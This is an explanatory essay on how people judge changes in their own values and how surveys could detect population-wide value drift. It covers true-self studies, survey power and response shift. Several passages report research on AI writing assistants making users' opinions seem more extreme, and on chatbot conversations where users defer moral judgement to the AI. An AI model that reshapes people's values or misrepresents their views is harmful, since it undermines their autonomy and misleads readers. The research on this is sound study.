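This can be true alongside consistency bias, because the two can apply to different changes. A person who believes she has always thought as she does now has no inferior past self to look down on. But people may overlook only some changes, those they had no reason to expect, and see the ones they do notice as improvements, so they don't see a loss in either case.

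People judge strangers much less generously than themselves. In the surveys on moral decline, most respondents said that people in general had become less honest and kind. The members of a population could therefore agree that its values had got worse, even if nearly all of them thought they had personally improved.

### Changes that seem to reveal the true self

Many people believe that everyone has a "true self", the most essential part of who they are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people see a change in someone else as coming from the true self when they approve of the change. Their two main studies had only 130 and 201 participants, so *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated them with 803 Americans.

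Participants read about people whose behaviour had changed. Some had changed for the better and some for the worse, in matters such as drinking, parenting or the treatment of ethnic minorities. Others had made a neutral change, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of four bad ones and 1.46 of four neutral ones. They clearly attributed more of the good changes than the bad ones to the true self, but still attributed more than half of the bad ones to it.

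In the second study, the changes were political. Lee and Feldman describe some people as having moved towards liberal values, for example from sexist to egalitarian, and others towards conservative ones, for example from unpatriotic to patriotic. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that the person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
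|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Conservatives rated even the liberal changes above the midpoint, perhaps because some of them, such as becoming generous instead of greedy, would please almost anyone.

A man whose own values have changed is like a participant who approves of the change. If he has become patriotic, he may feel that he has discovered who he really was, and that his earlier indifference was a phase. But the participants were judging strangers in short descriptions. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017) review the research and conclude that people believe they have a good true self, just as they believe others do. People would therefore probably judge their own changes in the same way, but the experiments did not test this.

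### Judging a change before it happens

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who judges a change in his values in advance. The nobleman has socialist ideals and will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self, and no longer as the husband she made the promise to.

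In middle age the nobleman may sincerely believe that he used to be naive, and he may no longer care about the ideals that would lead him to think otherwise. As a young man looking ahead, he still holds those ideals, so he can use them to judge what he would be losing.

The younger man could still be wrong. Another nobleman, born when landowners still owned serfs, might believe in serfdom, fear that he will grow soft, and make his wife promise to stop him if he ever tries to free his serfs. He would foresee the change as clearly as the first man and bind himself as firmly, but most people today would want his wife to break her promise.

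Parfit's nobleman also needs a wife whose ideals last longer than his. If years of living among landowners change her mind as well, she may gladly release him, and neither will think anything has gone wrong.

### Do people expect their values to change?

The nobleman protects his ideals because he expects them to fade. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) suggests that few people expect such change in themselves. The researchers asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences, and had them either report how much they had changed in the past ten years or predict how much they would change in the next ten. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. According to the archived data, most of the studies recruited participants through the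 website of a French television show, so the sample did not represent any population despite its size.

The psychologist Christian Jarrett objected that the evidence for past change came from people's memories (Jarrett, 2013, *"The end of history illusion" illusion*). People who look down on their past selves may exaggerate how much they have changed, so their modest forecasts of future change could be accurate. But consistency bias would make them remember too little change, which would mean the forecasts are even further off than they seem. Only records of actual change can show which error is larger.

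The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which the science writer David Berreby reported. Someone can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose that a man has a favourite food, band, hobby, friend and holiday spot, and that each has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. His best guess about each one is that it will stay the same. But the chance that at least one will change is:

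1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Someone can correctly predict no change five times and still expect to change. The same is true of ratings of values. A woman might think that in ten years she is equally likely to care two points more about tradition or two points less. She should then predict today's rating, and a researcher who subtracts one rating from the other will record that she expects no change.

In some cases, people may also be right to expect less change in future. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but did not expect to become more so over the next ten. According to the paper, this roughly matches how these traits develop with age, since openness rises until adolescence and then levels off. Not everyone expects less change, either. In *Cultural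 Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they recalled them changing, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they recalled.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) collected the records that Jarrett wanted. They followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Participants rated their personality traits and the importance of ten values, predicted their later ratings, and at the end recalled their first ratings. On average, people predicted slightly less change than they later recalled (by 0.18 standard deviations), which fits the end-of-history illusion. But recorded change exceeded recalled change by 0.51 standard deviations and predicted change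 by 0.72.

Noise probably explains part of this gap. It inflates recorded change more than predicted or recalled change, because people make a prediction or recall an old answer just after giving their current one. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires. The one with more consistent answers over two weeks (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.80) was the only measure that did not show the general pattern.

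The direction of people's forecasts is more revealing, because noise largely cancels out when rises and falls are averaged. Molouki and colleagues counted a rise in a trait or value as an improvement, since a separate group of people had said they would welcome a rise in almost all of them. Participants predicted more improvement than they later showed. On most measures, about as many got worse as got better, but few had expected to get worse. People who expect to change mostly for the better have little reason to try to keep their present values from changing.

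### Objecting to a change and accepting it anyway

People can object to a kind of change in general and still accept it when it happens to them. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, three of which involved a total of 2,939 writers in Britain. In the main study, 1,501 of these writers gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. An AI model then used one of these to write a new paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion.

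The writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. About 10,000 readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated both versions. The writers also rated how acceptable they would find each kind of distortion, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

| How AI changed the impression that writers made | Change in readers' ratings (out of 100) | Acceptable to writers (0–100) |
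|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More extreme in their opinions | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers said about themselves, such as how confident they were. Readers were less accurate when they read the AI's version, even though many writers thought that version represented them better.

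In a second study, with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a warning before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One of the warnings said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings had a reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. Warnings also failed to protect people's opinions in the autocomplete experiments of Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions is unlikely to explain the preference. But the warnings described a general tendency and did not show writers how readers saw their own paragraphs, so a writer could believe the warning and still assume that this paragraph was fine.

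Some writers may also have regarded seeming extreme as a loss but accepted it to get a better paragraph. In a third study, the researchers had software pick the AI draft that it predicted would exaggerate the writer's position least. This cut the increase in apparent extremity by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less clear and confident than the usual AI drafts did. The study measured how opinions came across to readers, so the writers' own opinions may not have changed.

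In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for distorted values in 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. An AI model rated each conversation for several risks, including that users would hand their moral judgements over to the chatbot. A user who regularly asked Claude who was right or wrong counted as a moderate case, and one who trusted only its ethical guidance counted as a severe case. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

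In these conversations, the chatbot could have replaced the user's values with its own, but the researchers found no conversation in this sample in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. They could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. They would have missed anyone who had adopted the chatbot's values and was happy with them.

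In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorted value judgements received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Ratings were much lower in conversations with signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted. But these signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the chatbot later said "it wasn't me". They were disowning an action they disapproved of, as the research on the true self would predict.

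### Learning, progress and regret

Sharma and colleagues count a value judgement as distorted if it is not authentic to the person's values. Their example is someone who recognises a forest's ecological importance but, under unconscious pressure from a chatbot, comes to believe that economic needs should come first. The same person might reach the same view after meeting families who need the work. Most people would call the second change learning, although the person would hold the same view and approve of it in either case.

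People can be right to approve of a change in their values after it has happened. Americans' opposition to interracial marriage in their own families has fallen sharply since 1990. By the values of those who objected in 1990, this was a loss. If we judged changes only by people's earlier values, we would have to call it a loss too, and we would also have to condemn the change of heart of any slave owner who came to oppose slavery.

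People whose values have changed have one advantage in judging the change, because they have held both views. But that helps only if they remember the old view and their reasons for it, and the evidence on recalled attitudes suggests that they often don't. A woman who remembers her old reasons as sillier than they were is comparing her new values with a distorted version of her old ones.

She could instead ask what changed her mind and whether she still approves of the change once she knows. Someone who came to support same-sex marriage after getting to know a couple will probably not mind learning that this was the cause. Someone who turned against it after months of using an assistant that argued only one side might want to think again. She can apply this test without completely trusting either her old values or her new ones, but she has to know the cause, which people often get wrong.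 Even when she identifies it correctly, a one-sided source can still lead someone to a sound conclusion.

Some people regret how they have changed. In the studies by Molouki and colleagues, participants remembered getting worse as well as getting better, and on average they did not overstate their improvement. The result was similar when participants in the second study decided for themselves which changes were improvements. Wilson and Ross found a more flattering pattern, but for distant past selves, whereas the participants in Molouki's studies looked back a year at most. It is therefore too strong to claim that people who see a change in their values will not count it as a loss.

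People can regret a change in their values because those values rarely all change at once. A man who has grown ruthless at work may still want to be a good father, and by that standard he can see that he has changed for the worse. Much of what people regret, such as the messages that Claude's users wished they had not sent, is also conduct that fell short of values they never gave up. Regret would be least likely if many of a person's values shifted together, because few of the old ones would remain to judge the change by.

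## Which records could show a population its own drift?

When many of a person's values shift together, the person is unlikely to notice through memory or regret. To detect such a shift, a population would need dated records from before it began.

### Five kinds of record

| Record | What it can show | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel study | Changes within individuals, even if they cancel out overall | People who come of age later, and people who drop out | Survey organisations and their funders |
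| Repeated cross-section | Net change in the whole population, including cohort replacement | Which individuals changed | Survey organisations and their funders |
| Diaries and letters | One person's concerns and reasons, in their own words | Everyone who wrote nothing or whose papers are lost | The writer, then heirs and archives |
| Text archives | What people published, including before surveys existed | Views that people kept private | Publishers, libraries and web companies |
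| Stored chatbot conversations | What people wrote and what the AI replied | Non-users, and whatever users don't mention | AI companies, and users who can delete them |

A country needs both panel surveys, which re-interview the same people, and repeated cross-sections, which draw a new sample each time. If support for marijuana rose in a town where nobody ever changed their mind about it, a panel would miss the rise, and a repeated cross-section would find it but not its cause. The US General Social Survey has mostly been a repeated cross-section, and Smith's *Repeated cross-sectional research* lists monitoring change and stability in attitudes among the purposes of the programme behind it.

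Surveys can show a change in values only if an earlier survey asked the same question. If no survey today asks how much people value making up their own minds, no later survey can show that they have stopped caring about it. Diaries and letters help because their writers choose the subject. An angry entry about a broken promise shows what the writer cared about, and often why. But few people keep diaries, and some who do write to impress a future reader, so diaries are a poor guide to the average person's values.

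Text archives cover far more people, but words change meaning. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* gives the example of "bullying". In the 1970s it referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It now also covers shunning, the behaviour of adults at work, and single or unintentional acts. If newspapers use the word more often, people may care more about cruelty, or they may only be using the word for more things. Archives also contain a growing amount of AI-written text, which may reflect a system's leanings more than those of the person who published it.

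Of these records, only chatbot conversations contain both the suspected cause and its possible effect. Researchers could follow how someone writes about loyalty over several years and check what the chatbot had said before each change. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues could not do this, because it rated each conversation separately. The company that makes the chatbot decides how long to keep the conversations and who may study them, although it has an interest in the result. Linking years of one person's conversations also creates an intimate file, which is a good reason not to keep the conversations.

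### How many people a survey needs

A survey can miss a slow drift because it includes too few people. Suppose that researchers draw simple random samples and want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (the survey's power). They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, in either direction, when nothing has changed. The numbers they need are:

people in each of two cross-sections = 2 × 7.85 ÷ shift²

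people in a panel = 2 × (1 − r) × 7.85 ÷ shift²

The shift is in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers in the two waves. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the power. A panel needs fewer people because comparing each person with themselves cancels out lasting differences between people.

| Shift to detect (standard deviations) | People in each cross-section | People in a panel (r = 0.6) |
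|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 630 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,510 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 15,700 |

On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.1 standard deviations is about five percentage points. A drift of 0.02 standard deviations a year is therefore about one point a year, well below the 2.5 points a year by which American support for legal marijuana rose. To detect a drift this slow within one year, researchers would need about 39,000 people per wave. If they wait five years, the drift reaches 0.1 standard deviations and 1,570 people per wave are enough, but five years of drift have already happened by the time they detect it.

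Real surveys need larger samples than these. Researchers often interview people in clusters, such as neighbourhoods, where people tend to give similar answers. Panels also lose members. If 30% drop out, researchers must start with about 900 people to end with 630. And a survey that tracks 50 values with a 5% false-alarm rate will show two or three shifts on average even if none has occurred. Researchers can set a stricter threshold, but that requires still more people.

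### What a panel cannot say about individuals

An early draft of the paper by Keskintürk and colleagues shows how 2,148 members of the General Social Survey panels answered the marijuana question in three interviews:

| Answers over three interviews | People |
|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 1,615 |
| Changed once, towards support | 268 |
| Changed once, towards opposition | 119 |
| Changed and changed back | 146 |

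Some of these changes must be errors, especially among the 146 who changed back, so the table does not show how many people really changed their minds.

Keskintürk and colleagues simulated a million populations that differed in how many people changed, how far and in which direction, and in how reliable the answers were. They kept the 911 simulations that came closest to the real data. In some of these, a large share of people had become slightly more favourable to legalisation, while in others a small group had moved a long way. The direction of change varied much less. In the median simulation, 82% of those who changed moved towards support.

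A panel can therefore show a population that it has drifted, and in which direction, but not whether most people moved too little to notice. The same problem affects questions where the average hardly moves. On abortion, the draft counted 230 people whose answers clearly moved towards support and 209 towards opposition. But in the researchers' simulations, populations in which almost nobody had changed also fitted the abortion data well.

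Identifying the people who changed is harder still. Keskintürk and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they knew who had changed. It correctly identified 43% of the changers in data resembling the marijuana panels, 36% in data resembling the abortion panels, and 61% in data resembling a study that asked 213 people 17 times about immigration spending. More interviews and more reliable questions help, but three old survey answers aren't enough to tell a particular woman with any confidence that her values have changed, and if she denies it, she may well be right.

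### When the scale changes instead of the value

Comparing old and new answers also assumes that the question still means the same thing to people. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, describe three kinds of response shift, which researchers who study patients' quality of life have to deal with. Suppose that a man rates how important honesty is to him, once at 30 and again at 50:

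- His standard may change, so that what he once called "very important" he now calls "fairly important" (recalibration).
- Other things may come to matter more to him than honesty (reprioritisation).
- He may come to think of honesty as being open about his feelings, when he used to think of it as not telling lies (reconceptualisation).

All three kinds of response shift are a nuisance for a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment worked. But reprioritisation is the change that someone studying value drift is looking for, so a method that removed every response shift would also remove the drift.

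Researchers usually detect recalibration with the then-test, which Howard and colleagues recommended. Right after rating themselves for the second time, people give a hindsight rating of how they were at the start, without trying to repeat their old answer. Researchers treat the difference between the current and hindsight ratings as the real change, and the difference between the original and hindsight ratings as recalibration. Both figures can mislead if people misremember how they were at the start.

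*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates the difficulty with Bill, an imaginary patient who sees his doctor six months after prostate surgery. He rates his present health at 5 out of 10 and thinks it was a 9 six months ago, because he didn't feel this bad then. His file shows that he rated it 3 at the time. His health has improved by two points compared with that original rating, but worsened by four compared with the then-test, his rating from memory. When the doctor reads out the old notes, Bill realises that he had forgotten how anxious he was, so at least some of the gap between the 3 and the 9 came from poor memory rather than a new standard.

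Consistency bias makes the then-test especially unsuitable for detecting value drift. Suppose a woman rates the importance of loyalty at 7 and ten years later at 4, and the scale means the same to her throughout. If her memory of her earlier view moves 70% of the way towards her present one, she will rate that earlier view at 4.9 on the then-test. Researchers would conclude that loyalty had become only 0.9 points less important to her, and that the other 2.1 points came from a change in how she uses the scale. If her memory moved all the way, they would find no drift.

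People who expect to have changed can make the opposite error and overestimate the change. *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)* studied patients who received new dentures. Their quality of life had improved when compared with the then-test, in which they rated their pre-treatment lives in retrospect, but not when compared with their original ratings. The researchers acknowledge that patients may have expected good dentures to help and therefore rated their earlier lives too low.

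Such errors are common. Among the 24 cancer patients interviewed for *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, only 60 of the 162 then-test answers, which rate an earlier state from memory, matched the original answer in both the period and the state described. The patients used different standards for the present and the past in 83 cases within the same session, compared with 70 cases between the two ordinary ratings, which were typically about six weeks apart. One woman rated her current quality of life 3 because she compared it with life before cancer, then rated the earlier period 7 because she compared it with the present.

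### Checking that questions keep their meaning

Researchers can also look for response shift without relying on memory, by asking several questions about the same value and checking whether the answers still fit together. They describe each answer with a simple equation:

answer = starting level + weight × value + noise

The starting level reflects how readily people agree with a question regardless of their values, and the weight reflects how closely the question is tied to the value. If both stay the same between surveys (measurement invariance), a change in the average answers reflects a change in the value. According to Sébille and colleagues, a changed starting level suggests recalibration, and a changed weight suggests reprioritisation. A question gaining or losing its link to the value suggests reconceptualisation.

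Suppose a survey has three questions about honesty, each with a weight of 1. Over ten years, average answers to two of them fall by half a point, while answers to the third, about white lies, stay the same. People may value honesty less but have become stricter about white lies. Or they may value honesty as much as ever, and the other two questions have changed meaning. The first explanation requires only one question to have changed, but the numbers alone can't rule out the second. The check would find nothing wrong if all three questions changed meaning in the same way, so it is weakest when a whole culture changes at once.

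Another method is to ask people to rate the same fixed description, or vignette, at each date. A survey might describe a man who lies to his employer to protect a friend, and ask how honest he is. If people rate him as more honest than they did ten years earlier, their standard of honesty has loosened. Quality-of-life researchers would correct for this change, but in research on values it may be part of the drift, so it makes sense to report it alongside people's answers about how much honesty matters.

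### When examples become rarer or more common

People's standards can also shift with how often they see examples of something. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

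The effect also occurred with moral judgements. Levari and colleagues had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject borderline ones. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. In further experiments with dots, the effect persisted even when researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent.

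When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue. The researchers did not test whether this happens with moral judgements. If it does, people would count fewer things as lies as lying spread, and might report being lied to as often as before. A survey would then show no change while honesty declined. Questions about specific acts should be less affected.

The direction of the effect depends on whether people learn when they are wrong. Lyu, Levari and colleagues tested this with 51 people in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). When blue dots became rare, people who got no feedback called more dots blue, while people who were told after each answer whether it was correct called fewer dots blue. Nobody can look up the correct answer to a moral question, so the results without feedback seem closer to how people make moral judgments,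 although friends' disapproval is also a kind of feedback.

It is also unclear whether the effect lasts, because participants in these experiments made all their judgements within a short series of trials. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point out that the leading explanation leaves open whether people's categories change permanently or only in response to what they have just seen. Either kind of change could affect surveys taken decades apart, because people at each date would judge by the examples around them at the time.

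### When the survey alters the answers

Panels interview the same people repeatedly, which can itself change them. Fresh samples avoid this problem. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, notes that repeated questions may improve answers by giving people time to think, but may also change their real attitudes and behaviour. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) compared panel members who had been in the survey for different lengths of time and found that earlier interviews had affected at least some answers.

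An experiment in Germany suggests that the problem is usually small. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, randomly assigned 5,598 members of an online panel to receive 16 extra weekly surveys about the pandemic. Another 799 continued to receive surveys every two months. The extra surveys had only minor effects, and only on questions directly related to the pandemic study. But a panel that asked people about AI and their values every week would be measuring change on the same topics it kept asking about, which is where these effects appeared. Its members might start to watch for changes that other people overlook.

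Panel members might also repeat their old answers to seem consistent, which would hide drift. Most members probably can't do this if the surveys are far enough apart. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, asked panel members to repeat an answer from four months earlier, and most could not remember it.

AI-generated answers are a newer problem. People who take online surveys for money can have a chatbot fill them in, and a fraudster can have software pose as hundreds of people. The effect on the average is:

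false shift = increase in the share of AI answers × gap between AI and human answers

If AI answers rise from none to 10% of a survey and differ from human answers by an average of one standard deviation, the survey will show a shift of 0.1 standard deviations even though nobody's values have changed. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain the same share of AI answers. The false shift would also look just like the drift people worry about, in which the population's answers move towards those of AI systems.

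Chatbot answers can distort panel surveys too. A man who answered for himself in 2020 and used a chatbot in 2026 may seem to have changed his mind when he hasn't. Interviewing some people in person at each date would help, because they would find it much harder to use a chatbot with an interviewer in the room. If the online answers drift and the in-person answers do not, AI-generated answers are one likely reason.

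### Did AI cause the shift?

Suppose good records show a real shift of 0.1 standard deviations over five years in which AI use grew quickly. A war, a recession, a change in the law or cohort replacement could also have caused it. Asking people what they would think if they had never used a chatbot would not establish whether AI was the cause, because people are poor at guessing how information has changed their attitudes.

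Records of how much each person uses AI would help. If a value weakened by 0.15 standard deviations among heavy users and by 0.05 among light users, the extra 0.10 might be due to AI. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,260 people in each of two panel groups, four times as many in total as detecting a single shift of 0.1. But heavy users may be younger, or work in jobs that are changing for other reasons, so the value might have weakened faster among them even without AI.

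Comparing people who use different assistants could help show whether AI is changing their values. If it is, and one assistant's answers favour individual freedom while another's favour loyalty to the group, their users' values should become less alike. People may choose an assistant that already suits them, so it also helps to look at updates, whose timing users don't control. If users' values start to change in a new direction soon after an update and other people's do not, AI becomes a much more likely cause. To make these comparisons, researchers need to know which version each person used and how it tended to answer, and companies hold most of that information.

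Random assignment removes the problem of people choosing their own assistants, but detecting small effects this way takes many participants. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. To detect an effect that small by comparing one answer per person, researchers would need about 13,600 people in each group, or fewer if they also used people's earlier answers.

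Experiments can also help show how much of a shift AI explains. Suppose using an assistant weakens a value by 0.02 standard deviations a year in an experiment, and half the population uses one. The direct effect on the population would be 0.01 a year. If surveys show the value weakening by 0.03 a year, two thirds of the drift must come from something else, or from effects of AI that the experiment missed.

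One such effect is influence on people who don't use AI. If users pass their changed views on to relatives, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest, the comparison group will drift too, and the experiment will underestimate how much AI changes views. Researchers could instead assign whole towns to different assistants. If they interviewed 100 people in each town, and 2% of the variation in answers lay between towns, they would need about three times as many people as in a simple random sample. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would then take about 47 towns in each group.

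Even that experiment would miss influences that reach every town at once, such as films and news that AI systems helped to make. Once nearly everyone uses AI or lives among people who do, researchers can still compare assistants and amounts of use, but their only evidence of a population without AI will be whatever surveys, letters and archives survive from earlier.
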